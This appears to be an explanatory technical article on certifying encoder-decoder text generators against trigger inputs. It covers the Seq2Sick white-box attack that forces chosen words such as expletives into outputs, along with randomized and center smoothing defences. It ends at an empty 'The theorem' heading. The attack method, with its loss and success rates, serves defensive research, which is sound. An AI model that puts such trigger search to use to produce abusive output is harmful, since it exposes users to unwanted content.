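# Certified robustness of sequence-to-sequence text generators against injected trigger inputs

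## Encoder-decoder generators and the inputs that trigger unwanted output

An encoder-decoder text generator, also called a sequence-to-sequence or seq2seq model, is a neural network that turns one text into another, such as an English sentence into a German one or a news report into a headline. A few well-chosen words in the input can make such a model produce profanity or abuse. Developers can test for this and train against it, but neither shows that no such words remain. Certified robustness is the attempt to prove it. Such a proof, called a certificate, establishes that a stated property of the output holds for every input change within a stated limit.

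Most large language models are now decoder-only, meaning that a single network handles both the input and the output. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, trained both kinds at sizes from about 150 million to 8 billion parameters. The decoder-only models used computing power more efficiently in pretraining, but after instruction tuning the encoder-decoders did about as well on the test tasks and ran more efficiently. Encoder-decoders are still used where the output is a constrained rewrite of the input. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) lists summarisation, translation and grammatical correction among the tasks on which they remain competitive. New encoder-decoders still appear, including a family of lightweight open models, based on Google's Gemma 3, that Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *T5Gemma 2*.

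### From the sentence to the encoded representation

*Profanity-Avoiding Training Framework for Seq2seq Models with Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) tests the first training framework to offer a proof against profanity triggers. The test uses Yelp data, and the task is sentiment transfer, which here means rewriting a favourable sentence as an unfavourable one on the same subject. For example, the defended model rewrote the restaurant review line "food is always amazing no matter what i order ." as "food is always a complete waste of money .", which is an acceptable output.

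The model first splits the input into tokens, units from a vocabulary that its builders fixed in advance. The review line has ten tokens if each word and the full stop count as one. Modern systems mostly use pieces of words as tokens instead. For example, the textbook chapter *Machine Translation* shows a tokeniser splitting "feud" into "fe" and "ud". During training, the model learns an embedding for each token, a list of numbers that represents the token in all later calculations.

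The encoder turns the ten embeddings into ten new vectors, h₁ to h₁₀, which together form the encoded representation h. Each vector depends on the whole sentence. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) uses two recurrent networks, which process tokens in order and carry a running state. One goes through the sentence forwards, the other goes through it backwards, and the encoder joins their states at every word. The vector for "amazing" therefore contains some information about both "food is always" and "no matter what i order". Transformer encoders get a similar result by using the vectors at all positions to compute each new vector, in every layer.

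Earlier encoder-decoders compressed the whole input into a single fixed-length vector. Bahdanau and colleagues suspected that this was a bottleneck, and their results support this. On English-to-French translation, their model scored 26.75 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation, against 17.82 for a single-vector model trained on sentences of the same lengths. The single-vector model also got much worse as sentences grew longer.

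What replaced the single vector was attention. Before writing output token number i, the decoder computes a weight αᵢⱼ for each input token j. The weights are positive and sum to one, and the decoder uses them to form a weighted sum of the encoder's vectors:

cᵢ = αᵢ₁h₁ + αᵢ₂h₂ + … + αᵢ₁₀h₁₀

The weights come from a small network that scores how well each hⱼ fits the decoder's current state, so they change from step to step. When the decoder is about to generate "waste", most of the weight might be on the vector for "amazing", the word whose meaning has to be reversed. Transformers compute the scores differently but take the same kind of weighted sum, in a step called cross-attention.

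The input reaches the decoder only through h, so any edit to the review can change the output only by changing h. For this reason, the 2021 framework places its guarantee on h rather than on the words.

### Choosing each output token

At every step the decoder computes a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each score and dividing it by the sum of the exponentials. In an invented example, the probabilities after "food is always" are 0.5 for "a", 0.3 for "terrible", and 0.2 for all other tokens combined. A separate step then chooses the next token.

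Greedy decoding always chooses the most probable token, here "a". It is deterministic, so the same model with the same context produces exactly the same string every time (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Large Language Models*). Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so "terrible" would come up in about three runs out of ten. Dividing the logits by a constant, called the temperature, before the softmax moves sampling towards or away from greedy decoding. Under either method, the chosen token joins the context for the next step, so one changed token early on can change the rest of the sentence.

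Greedy decoding can miss the most probable sentence, because the most probable first token may not begin the most probable sequence. *Machine Translation* gives a toy case with the words "yes" and "ok". "Yes" is the likelier opening, at 0.5 against 0.4, but the best continuation of "ok" has probability 0.7 and the best continuation of "yes" only 0.4. Greedy decoding therefore produces a sequence with probability 0.20 and misses one with probability 0.28. Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial outputs at each step. It is the usual method in translation but works badly for open-ended text. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) found that searching for the likeliest text yields bland or repetitive prose, and proposed sampling each token from only the group that holds most of the probability. Jurafsky and Martin describe sampling as the most common method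 in large language models.

Zhang and colleagues' 2021 framework assumes greedy decoding, which affects what can be proved. Greedy decoding produces an expletive only if the expletive scores higher than every other token at some step, whereas sampling will eventually produce any expletive with a nonzero probability. If expletives together had a probability of 0.001 at each of the nine steps of "food is always a complete waste of money .", greedy decoding would never produce one, while sampling would produce at least one in about 0.9% of outputs.

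### Why the unwanted words are there at all

Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of each token that comes next in the training text. The procedure doesn't distinguish polite text from rude text. If angry reviewers in the corpus swear about cold food, a model that predicts their reviews well must assign swear words some probability in sentences about cold food. Jurafsky and Martin make the same point about bias, noting that a model trained on many sentences in which the professor is "he" may come to associate professors with male pronouns.

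Cleaning the training corpus can't remove all offensive text because, as Zhang and colleagues note, nobody can list every offensive expression. The generator may never reproduce what remains in response to an ordinary input, but somebody may find a trigger input, whose words are chosen to make the generator produce the unwanted content. Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and suspended it within 16 hours, after users had got it to post racist and misogynistic messages. Users produced many of those messages by getting Tay to repeat what they typed, so the episode is better evidence that people will attack a public generator than that its training text was at fault.

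### Seq2Sick: searching for the trigger

Tay's users searched for trigger inputs by hand. *Seq2Sick* (Cheng, Yi and colleagues, 2018; published at AAAI in 2020) turned the search into an optimisation problem, and Zhang and colleagues later used the method as their main attack. The method is white-box, meaning the attacker has the model's parameters and can compute how a small shift in any input embedding would change any output score.

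The attacker picks a keyword k that must appear somewhere in the output. For each output position t, let zₜ(k) be the keyword's logit and mₜ the highest logit of any other token. The loss, which the attack tries to make as small as possible, is

L = the minimum over all positions t of max{ −ε, mₜ − zₜ(k) }

where ε is a safety margin, zero or larger. The difference mₜ − zₜ(k) is the keyword's deficit at position t, and once it is negative the keyword is the top choice there. Because of the minimum, the attack needs to win at only one position. In "food is always a complete waste of money ." an expletive might trail by six points at most positions and by one and a half at the fifth, where the decoder chose "complete". The search then pushes at the fifth. With several keywords the losses add up, and a mask stops two keywords from competing for the same slot.

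Without a penalty on δᵢ, the shift applied to the embedding of input word i, this search would rewrite the whole input. Cheng and colleagues therefore penalize the sum of the lengths ‖δᵢ‖, known as the group lasso. Each word's penalty is proportional to the length of its shift, however small, which drives the less useful shifts to exactly zero and leaves those words unchanged. Summing the squared lengths would barely penalize small shifts, so nearly every word would move a little and most would end up as different words.

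A shifted embedding is usually not the embedding of any word. Cheng and colleagues tried rounding each vector to the nearest real word after the search had finished, but this failed on all 100 sentences they tested from Gigaword, a news summarisation dataset, because the nearest word was often far from the optimised vector. Seq2Sick instead projects the vectors back to real words at every iteration, which keeps the search close to inputs that somebody could type. It also uses a penalty to keep the vectors close to existing embeddings between projections.

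Cheng and colleagues tested the method on summarisation and English-to-German translation. They chose keywords at random after removing stop words such as "the", and counted an attack as a success only if all the keywords appeared in the output.

| Task (average input length) | Keywords | Success rate | Words changed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarisation, Gigaword (30.1 words) | 1 | 99.8% | 2.04 |
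| | 2 | 96.5% | 4.96 |
| | 3 | 43.0% | 8.86 |
| Translation, Multi30k (11.5 words) | 1 | 100.0% | 1.8 |
| | 2 | 91.0% | 4.0 |
| | 3 | 69.6% | 5.3 |

On two further summarisation datasets, the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time with one keyword and about 38% of the time with three. In another test, the attack had to change the output word at every position. It succeeded for 84% to 86% of summaries and 89.4% of translations.

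In their abstract, Cheng and colleagues report high success from changing fewer than three words. That holds for a single keyword but not for two or three, and the three-keyword translation attack replaced nearly half of the average sentence. The altered inputs can also be nonsense. To force the German for "dog sits", the attack turned a caption about men in swim trunks into one that begins "Two men wearing dog Leon comes in the air". Cheng and colleagues argue that meaning mostly survives, since a sentiment classifier changed its label for only 2.2% of 500 altered sentences, but a sentence can keep its sentiment after it stops making sense. Such conspicuous changes are a problem for an attacker who has to avoid notice when slipping words into a document that other people will summarise, but not for a user who types the input and wants to see the model swear.

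Cheng and colleagues conclude that seq2seq models are more robust than image classifiers, because an attacker cannot make arbitrarily small changes to words and because forcing one particular output sentence is hard. Both observations are fair, but they offer little reassurance about profanity. An attacker needs only one offensive word in any position, which corresponds to the easiest rows of the table, and can pick from a long list of such words. Because the experiments used random keywords, they leave open whether a word that is rare in the training text is equally easy to force.

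Seq2Sick got "police arrest" into a headline about food shortages in North Korea by replacing "korea" with "detectives" and "entering" with "apprehended" in the input. The model wrote "north police arrest fourth winter of food shortages". Cheng and colleagues found that the inserted words and the target keywords tend to occur together in the training data, which suggests that the attack mostly works through associations the model already has.

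These figures all come from older models. The summariser was a two-layer recurrent network with 500 hidden units, trained on 380,000 examples. Against a transformer, the one-keyword success rate was 17% lower but still above 80%. Newer work suggests that small edits are still effective, though the two results below don't concern forcing a chosen word into an output. In an example from *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026), swapping one letter of "silicon" for a Cyrillic look-alike removed the lead sentence, which contained the main technical finding, from an otherwise coherent summary. *One Word is Enough* (2026) reports success rates of up to 91% from one-word edits against neural rankers, which order documents by relevance and don't generate text. Other researchers have searched for triggers that would force a chosen word into a dialogue model's output.

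### Replaced words and added words

Seq2Sick only replaces words, which is called substitution. It shifts the embeddings of words already in the sentence, so the number of tokens stays the same. In the review line, a substitution attack could replace "amazing" or "order" with another word, and the line would still have ten tokens in the same positions.

An insertion adds tokens without changing the existing ones. The attacker leaves "food is always amazing no matter what i order" intact and puts a trigger word before, after or inside it, bringing the total to eleven tokens. The phrase "injected trigger" suggests this kind of edit, which is the natural method for someone who can append text to a message but cannot rewrite it. Zhang and colleagues include both word replacement and added text among the edits they consider. They also describe Seq2Sick as adding triggers to the input, but it does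 not, so a model's resistance to Seq2Sick is not direct evidence that it resists insertions.

After a substitution, h still consists of ten vectors, and we can measure how far each has moved from its original value. Inserting one word gives h eleven vectors, so the distance between the old h and the new h is undefined until we specify how to align the two or compress each into a single vector. If the trigger goes at the front, every original word also shifts by one place. A limit of "at most two words replaced" likewise doesn't cover even one added word.

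### Defences that survived attacks and defences with proofs

Most defences are empirical, and the evidence for them is a list of attacks that failed on a set of test sentences. The best-known kind is *adversarial training*, which trains the model on deliberately damaged examples. *AdvSumm* (2025), a method for reducing bias in summaries, applies it to the encoder's output, h. It searches within a fixed distance of h for a shift that makes the model do badly, then trains the model to do well despite that shift. This can make a model much harder to attack, but the search uses gradient steps and may miss a worse shift nearby.

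Seq2Sick shows why failed attacks are weak evidence that a model is safe. Its simpler method, which rounds to real words only at the end, failed in all 100 attempts, and that result alone could have suggested that the summariser was safe. When the attack instead rounded to real words at every step (projection), it succeeded between 43.0% and 99.8% of the time on the same dataset, depending on the number of keywords.

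A tester also cannot try every variant of an input. Bahdanau and colleagues used a vocabulary of 30,000 words per language. At that size, the ten-token review line has about 300,000 variants with one word replaced, which a patient tester could run, but about 40 billion with two words replaced. Each new sentence has its own set of variants to test.

A certified defence relies on a proof that covers every variant of an input within a stated limit, including those that no known attack would find, rather than on a list of failed attacks. If the proof is sound and the deployed model meets its assumptions, no attack within that limit can succeed. An attacker can still go outside the limit, for example by replacing three words when the proof covers only two, or by adding a word when it covers only replacements.

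## What a certificate for a text generator can promise

To state a certificate precisely, write x for the original input, x′ for a changed one, and G(x) for the generator's output. The certificate then proves a statement of the form

for every x′ with dist(x, x′) ≤ r, the output G(x′) has property P.

A certified radius of 3 means little until we know what dist counts and what P is.

*SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of certified robustness that focuses on classifiers, distinguishes two kinds of method. Deterministic methods never certify an input that an attacker could break, while probabilistic ones may do so with a small preset probability, such as 0.1%. When a method of either kind fails to certify an input, it usually remains unclear whether the input is vulnerable or the method is too loose to prove it safe. Some methods always determine whether an input is vulnerable, but this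 problem is NP-complete, and these methods don't scale to networks of ordinary size.

### Where to measure the change

The most direct measure counts tokens. The Hamming distance is

dist(x, x′) = the number of positions i at which xᵢ ≠ x′ᵢ.

Replacing "amazing" with "awful" in the review line gives a Hamming distance of 1. *CluCERT* (2025) uses this measure for text classifiers, so a certified radius of 2 there means that replacing one or two tokens never changes the predicted class. The Hamming distance is undefined when x and x′ differ in length, but the edit distance still applies, since it is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns x into x′. Putting one trigger word in front of the review line gives an edit distance of 1. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) certifies classifiers against edits measured this way.

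A second option is to measure how far the word vectors move. If eᵢ and e′ᵢ are the embeddings of the i-th token before and after the change, then

dist(x, x′) = √(‖e₁ − e′₁‖² + … + ‖eₙ − e′ₙ‖²).

Shifting the vector for "amazing" by 0.3 and leaving the other nine vectors unchanged gives a distance of 0.3. This measure lets researchers reuse methods developed for images, where small continuous changes are natural. But words are isolated points in the embedding space. If the nearest other word to "amazing" is 0.8 away, a certified radius of 0.5 covers no replacement of that word. Huang and colleagues make the related criticism that existing certificates in embedding space typically fail to cover edits of any size.

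The third option, which Zhang and colleagues chose, is to measure the change in the encoded representation:

dist(x, x′) = d(h(x), h(x′)), for some distance d between vectors.

They give two reasons for defining the radius in h. A radius is hard to specify for discrete tokens whose embeddings the model learns from scratch. Edits also come in many forms, and almost all of them change h. For example, if replacing the word "order" and appending a trigger word each move h by 0.2, a radius of 0.25 covers both.

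Attackers edit words, but we can't tell from a radius in h how many edits it covers. To get a guarantee about words, we also need a bound on how far a given number of edits can move h. Without that bound, a tester can still encode an altered sentence and check whether its h lies within the radius, but a certificate was meant to replace this sentence-by-sentence testing.

### Four properties of the output

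The property P usually takes one of four forms. In the table, B is a set of unwanted texts, such as all sentences that contain a word from a list of expletives. Each condition must hold for every x′ within the limit.

| Promise | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stability | G(x′) = G(x) | The output stays "food is always a complete waste of money .", word for word |
| Validity | G(x′) is not in B | The wording may change, but no listed expletive appears |
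| Closeness | d(G(x), G(x′)) ≤ ε | At most two words of the output change |
| Probability cap | Pr[G(x′) is in B] ≤ ε | At most one run in a million has a listed expletive |

The terms stability and validity come from Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, who defined them for an attacker who tampers with the training data, not with the input. Let f be a model trained on a dataset, and let f̃ be the result of the same training on a version that differs in at most k items. Token i of the response to prompt x is k-stable if

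f̃(x)[i] = f(x)[i] for every such f̃.

Validity concerns a particular harmful sentence t₁, t₂, …, t_T. The generation is valid at token i if no such f̃, given the prompt and the first i − 1 tokens of that sentence, continues with tᵢ. In both cases, the radius is the smallest number of changed items at which the property can fail. Ghitu and Wicker prove lower bounds on the radius by having models trained on separate parts of the data vote on each token. Their proofs don't cover attacks through the input, such as triggers, which they leave as an open problem. The definitions can be adapted to trigger inputs by replacing "every dataset within k changes" with "every input within radius r", and the table states them in that form.

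Ghitu and Wicker illustrate the need for stability with a laboratory instruction to add 2.3 g of CuSO4. Changing almost any token, such as a digit, changes the procedure. They illustrate validity with cleaning advice, where the safe answer begins with "You" and recommends bleach and water, while the dangerous one begins with "To" and recommends mixing bleach with ammonia. Changing "You" to "To" violates stability at the first token but is harmless by itself.

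A generator can have either property, stability or validity, without the other. Suppose it responds to the unaltered review line with "food is always" and an expletive, and gives the same output for every change within the radius. It is stable, but its output is profane and therefore not valid. Now suppose replacing one input word changes the output from "a complete waste of money" to "a total waste of money". The generator is not stable, but the new output is still acceptable. Stability guarantees validity only when the clean output (the output for the unaltered input) is acceptable.

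Zhang and colleagues prove that outputs are stable, so their framework relies on a separate component to make the clean output acceptable, by penalising outputs close to listed profanities. In deployment, the developer sees only the input that arrives, not the innocent sentence it may have started as. If that input is a trigger and produces abuse, a stability certificate computed around it proves that neighbouring inputs produce the same abuse.

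Validity is only as good as the set B. It doesn't cover an insult that is missing from the list, and a generator that answers everything with a full stop satisfies it. A quality score can fix the second problem. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, study models that answer questions from retrieved passages, some of which an attacker may have planted. Their certificate is a floor τ on the quality of the answer:

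M(r′, a) ≥ τ for every response r′ that the attacker can cause,

where M scores the response against a reference answer a. If M is 1 for acceptable responses and 0 for all others, a floor of 1 amounts to validity, and an empty answer fails.

The probability cap suits generators that sample. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, cap the probability of an unwanted text for every possible input, not just those within a fixed radius. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, express the cap as a lower bound on the probability of a safe output. A judge scores each output 1 if it is safe and 0 if it is not, and g(x) is the average score when the model answers randomly altered copies of x. If g(x′) ≥ 0.99 for every x′ within a given number of token changes of x, unsafe outputs have a probability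 of at most 1%. Chen and colleagues say such certificates may be difficult to obtain in practice, and they certify a detector of harmful prompts instead.

### From one token to a whole sentence

Zhang and colleagues state their theorem for a single decoding step and say that this loses no generality. Extending the theorem to a whole sentence requires a further argument, which works under greedy decoding.

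Let y₁, …, y_L be the clean output, including the marker that ends the text. Let R_t be the radius at step t, computed with the correct earlier tokens in place. That is, if the decoder has y₁, …, y_{t−1} as its context and h moves by less than R_t, the most probable token is still y_t. Now suppose that h moves by less than the smallest of these radii. There are no earlier tokens at step 1, and the shift is below R₁, so the decoder chooses y₁. This gives step 2 the correct context, and since the shift is also below R₂, the decoder chooses y₂. The same reasoning applies at every later step, so the whole sentence has the radius

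R = min over t of R_t.

For example, suppose the output is "cold food" followed by the end marker, and the three tokens have radii of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7. The sentence radius is the smallest of these, 0.4, so a shift of 0.3 can't change the output. A shift of 0.5 can't change the first token, but it might change the second to "soup". If it does, the third radius no longer applies, even though 0.5 is less than 0.7, because that radius holds only for the context "cold food" and the decoder now has "cold soup". The end marker needs its own radius because otherwise the proof wouldn't rule out extra words after "food".

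Adding a token can lower the minimum but never raise it, so long outputs tend to have small radii. If the method is probabilistic, the chances of error also add up. The nine-token output about wasted money needs ten step certificates, including one for the end marker. If each has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 1%.

Ghitu and Wicker use the same minimum over the tokens' radii for changes to the training data, for both stability and validity. For validity, this minimum is safe but can be lower than necessary. An attacker who wants the answer to begin "mix bleach with ammonia" has to succeed at every word, so blocking any one word stops the attack. Suppose each word is one token and the four tokens have validity radii of 5, 40, 3 and 60 changed training items. The minimum is 3, but no attacker who changes fewer than 60 items can produce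 the phrase.

The induction relies on the earlier tokens staying fixed, but validity allows them to change, so a proof of validity for a whole output has to cover every context that an attacker could bring about. Xiang and colleagues do this by extending each partial answer in every possible way and taking the lowest score among the finished answers. In one version of their method, the model predicts the next token from each retrieved passage separately, and the system adds up the probabilities. A single planted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total, so the gap between the top two tokens limits which tokens an attacker can produce. If the gap is large, only the top token is possible. If it is medium, the token that the model would choose without any passages is also possible, and if it is small, the attacker may be able to force any token. The framework, which also has a version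 based on keyword counts, answered 71% of RealtimeQA questions correctly and could certify a correct answer for 38%. The number of branches grows quickly, since twenty steps with two possible tokens each already give about a million answers.

### Why sampling breaks the argument

Xiang and colleagues focus on greedy decoding because it allows a deterministic analysis. With sampling, the induction fails at the first step, because R₁ guarantees only that y₁ remains the most probable token, and a sampler may pick a different one. If the clean token has probability 0.8 at each of three steps, a run on the unmodified input reproduces the clean sentence only 51% of the time (0.8³), so exact stability fails even at radius zero.

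Researchers comparing a model's outputs under two prompts can remove chance from the comparison by reusing the same random numbers. They do this with the Gumbel-max trick, which adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each token's logit and chooses the token with the highest total. This gives the same probabilities as ordinary sampling. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) records these numbers, changes the input and replays them, and *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) also requires the same values in both runs. In an example from *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (2025), tokens A and B have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. If the random numbers lead to A, the same numbers cannot lead to B after B's probability falls to 0.3.

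If the random numbers are fixed, the generator again picks the highest total at each step, so the induction works for that one set of numbers. But a deployed sampler draws new numbers on every run, so an attacker can submit the same trigger input a thousand times and get a new set each time.

A probability cap extends to independent sampling, but the caps add up across steps. If the unwanted tokens have a total probability of at most q at each step, for every context and every input within the limit, then an output of L tokens contains at least one of them with probability at most L × q.

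### Center smoothing

*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) certifies that a model's output stays close to the original when its input changes slightly. The method was developed for models with complex outputs such as images. It is a form of randomised smoothing, which replaces a model's prediction with its average or majority prediction under random noise. Taking the majority usually works for a classifier, but a text generator may produce a different sentence on each of a thousand noisy runs, leaving no majority to take.

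Kumar and Goldstein instead take the centre of the model's outputs on noisy inputs. The input x must be a vector, which for a text generator could be h. The procedure adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to x many times and runs the model on each noisy copy. It then searches for the smallest ball, in a chosen distance d between outputs, that contains at least half of the results. The smoothed output f̄(x) is the centre of that ball.

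Suppose a ball of radius R around f̄(x) holds more than half of the noisy outputs not only for x but for every x′ within distance ε₁ of x. Then

d(f̄(x), f̄(x′)) ≤ 2R.

The proof compares two balls that each hold at least half of the noisy outputs of the changed input x′. The first has radius R and centre f̄(x), and it holds more than half. The second, centred at f̄(x′), is the smallest ball that holds at least half, so its radius is at most R. The two shares add up to more than one, so some output y lies in both balls. Since y is at most R from each centre, the centres are at most 2R apart by the triangle inequality.

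Finding R does not require trying every x′. For Gaussian noise, a ball that holds a share p of the outputs for x holds at least a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε₁/σ) of the outputs for x′, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. To guarantee that the ball holds at least half of the outputs for x′, it must hold at least a share Φ(ε₁/σ) of the outputs for x. This share is about 84% when ε₁ equals σ and about 98% when ε₁ is twice σ.

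Finding the exact centre can be intractable, so Kumar and Goldstein use the sampled output with the smallest median distance to the others, which raises the bound from 2R to 3R. This would suit text, since the result is always a sentence the generator produced. Their abstract lists language among the possible outputs, but their main experiments are all on images. For a face detector, the median certificate guaranteed at least 80% overlap between the box for the original image and the box for any version altered within the limit. These certificates hold with 99% probability.

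Sentences have no similarity measure as obvious as overlap is for boxes around faces. Replacing "complete" with an expletive in "food is always a complete waste of money ." takes one word edit, while turning the sentence into the polite "i never enjoy anything i order here ." takes eight. Edit distance therefore puts the profane version much closer to the original than the harmless one. If 90% of the noisy outputs were within two word edits of the centre and ε₁ equalled σ, the practical bound would be six edits, enough to replace six words with expletives.

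A distance between sentence vectors might do better. Kumar and Goldstein allow cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors), but it satisfies the triangle inequality only up to a factor of two. In their experiment with another distance of this kind, that factor raised the practical bound from 3R to 10R. Cosine distance never exceeds 2, so a bound of 10R is useless unless R is below 0.2. The vectors for an abusive complaint and a polite one about the same meal would also have to be far apart. Under any distance, staying within ε of the clean output rules out profanity only if every text in B is more than ε away from that output. Under edit distance, even ε = 1 is too large if an expletive can replace a single word.

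## Trigger-resisting training: smoothing the encoder's output

Choosing the next token is a classification problem, with one class for each token in the vocabulary. Whole sentences rarely repeat across noisy runs, which is why center smoothing needs a center, but single tokens do repeat. Zhang and colleagues can therefore use a simpler certificate, originally developed for image classifiers. In *trigger-resisting training* (TRT), one part of their framework, they smooth the decoder with random noise, which gives each output token its own certified radius.

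### Gaussian smoothing of a classifier

The certificate they adapt comes from Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Let f be a classifier whose input x is a vector, such as the pixel values of an image. The smoothed classifier f̂ adds Gaussian noise ε, with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and returns the class that f chooses most often:

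f̂(x) = the class c with the largest Pr[f(x + ε) = c].

Suppose that f chooses the top class A with probability p_A and the runner-up B with probability p_B. Then f̂ returns A for every input whose Euclidean distance from x is less than

R = (σ/2) (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. If p_A = 0.8 and p_B = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 0.84, Φ⁻¹(p_B) is −1.28, and R is 1.06σ.

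To see why the formula holds, imagine an attacker who shifts x by δ. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it. Points ahead of x, in the direction of δ, become more likely and points behind it become less likely, by a factor that depends only on how far along δ the point lies. Class A therefore loses the most when its region lies as far back as possible. In that worst case, a flat boundary at right angles to δ separates A from everything else. A share p_A of the noise falls behind this boundary, so the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p_A) ahead of x. The shift uses up ‖δ‖ of that distance and leaves A with a share of

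Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

The runner-up gains the most when its region lies as far as possible in the direction of the shift, which raises its share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). Setting the two classes' worst-case shares equal and solving for ‖δ‖ gives R, the Euclidean distance within which class A is sure to stay on top. In the example, a shift of σ leaves A ahead by 44% to 39% in the worst case, and at 1.06σ both have about 41%.

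The argument assumes nothing about how f works, so f can be a neural network of any size. Cohen and colleagues also prove that one can't certify a larger radius from the two probabilities alone. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) gives a second proof, which Zhang and colleagues later followed. It shows that when any function with values between 0 and 1 is averaged over Gaussian noise, Φ⁻¹ of the average changes by at most ‖δ‖/σ when the input moves by δ. Unlike the first proof, which covers only a network's final choices, this one also covers its probabilities.

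### What a radius costs

Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling. They use 100 noisy runs to guess the top class, then a larger fresh set to find a lower bound on p_A. They set p_B to its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

Suppose 1,000 noisy runs all return the same class. If the true probability of that class were p, the chance of this would be p¹⁰⁰⁰, which is below 0.1% whenever p is below 0.9931. We can therefore say with 99.9% confidence that p_A is at least 0.9931, which gives a radius of about 2.46σ. With 100,000 unanimous runs, the radius is about 3.81σ, so a hundred times as many runs increases it by little more than half.

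Raising σ can also enlarge the radius, but it makes the inputs harder to recognise. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the smoothed classifier was right 67% of the time at σ = 0.25 but only 44% at σ = 1. Certifying one photograph with 100,000 runs took 110 seconds. Prediction without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 runs, but with so few runs the procedure returned no answer for 12% of the photographs.

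A generator has to repeat these runs for every token. The output "food is always a complete waste of money ." needs ten certificates, so at 100,000 runs each, it takes a million decoder steps instead of ten. Hardware can process the runs for one token in parallel, but it can't start on the next token until the system has combined their results, because every run needs the same context. Ghitu and Wicker describe the same delay in their ensembles, whose models vote on each token. They consider the overhead of 500 voting models infeasible for real-time responses.

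Requiring more confidence reduces the radius only slightly. Keeping the chance of any error in the whole sentence to 0.1% means allowing each of the ten certificates a 0.01% chance of error. With 1,000 unanimous runs, this reduces the radius from 2.46σ to 2.36σ.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds a classifier that labels the model's finished response, then certifies that label instead of each token. This takes only one certificate per response, but every noisy run has to generate a whole response. The wording can change freely as long as the label stays the same.

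### Adding the noise to h

Zhang and colleagues add the noise to h rather than to the words, again because discrete tokens have no natural radius and almost every kind of edit changes h. This also saves some computation, since the encoder runs once per input and only the decoder has to run repeatedly.

An added layer divides h by its length, so h always has length one and only its direction carries information. Two vectors of length one are at most 2 apart, which gives a scale for judging any radius in h.

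On that scale, Gaussian noise would give small radii. Its typical length in d dimensions is σ√d, so noise about as long as h has σ = 1/√d. For a vector with 256 entries, σ would be 0.0625, and 1,000 unanimous runs would certify a radius of about 0.15, compared with only 0.05 for a vector with 2,560 entries. *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes this as a general problem for smoothing with Gaussian noise, because the maximum radius it can certify falls in proportion to 1/√d.

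Zhang and colleagues instead draw the noise from the von Mises-Fisher (vMF) distribution, a bell-shaped distribution over directions. They give two reasons for this choice. The distribution fits cosine similarity, which they use elsewhere in the framework to compare sentences, and it varies the overall direction of a vector instead of making minor changes to each entry. For a vector x of length one with p entries, the density is

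f(x; μ, κ) = C_p(κ) exp(κ μᵀx),

where μ, also of length one, is the mean direction and κ is the concentration. The product μᵀx is the cosine of the angle between x and μ. The constant

C_p(κ) = κ^(p/2−1) / [(2π)^(p/2) I_(p/2−1)(κ)]

makes the total probability one, and I is a standard function called the modified Bessel function of the first kind.

At κ = 0, every direction is equally likely. As κ grows, the samples gather around μ, but how tightly also depends on the number of dimensions. In three dimensions, κ = 10 gives an average cosine of 0.9 between a sample and μ, equivalent to an angle of about 26 degrees. In 256 dimensions, the same κ gives an average cosine of only 0.04, or about 88 degrees, because far more directions are nearly perpendicular to μ. Raising the average to 0.9 would require a κ of about 1,200.

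*Spherical Latent Spaces for Stable Variational Autoencoders* (Xu and Durrett, 2018) had already used vMF noise in text generation and noted that higher dimensions need a larger κ. Its model encodes a sentence as a direction μ and generates text from a random direction near μ. To sample that direction, the model picks its cosine w with μ and a random unit vector v perpendicular to μ, then combines them as wμ + v√(1 − w²). In a test with 50 dimensions, κ = 80 worked best, which corresponds to an average cosine with μ of about 0.74.

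Zhang and colleagues set κ to 10 and every entry of μ to 1/256. Their encoder has a hidden size of 256, and if μ also has 256 entries, its length is 1/16 instead of the required 1. Entries of 1/16 would give the right length, so the printed value may be a mistake. If they did use 1/256, the concentration is even weaker, because only the product κμ enters the density, and it is the same as for a μ of length 1 with κ = 0.625. The size of h is also unclear, because their definition of the smoothed decoder joins the vectors of all the input tokens into one. For the ten-token review line, h would then have at least 2,560 entries, and the length of μ would vary with the length of the input.

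With either value of κ, the direction of the noise is close to uniformly random. The noise is as long as h and almost at right angles to it, so adding it to h turns h by about 45 degrees. A decoder has to tolerate a large disturbance to keep choosing the same token. Xu and Durrett centre their noise on the encoder's output, whereas Zhang and colleagues report a μ that is the same for every sentence.

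### The theorem

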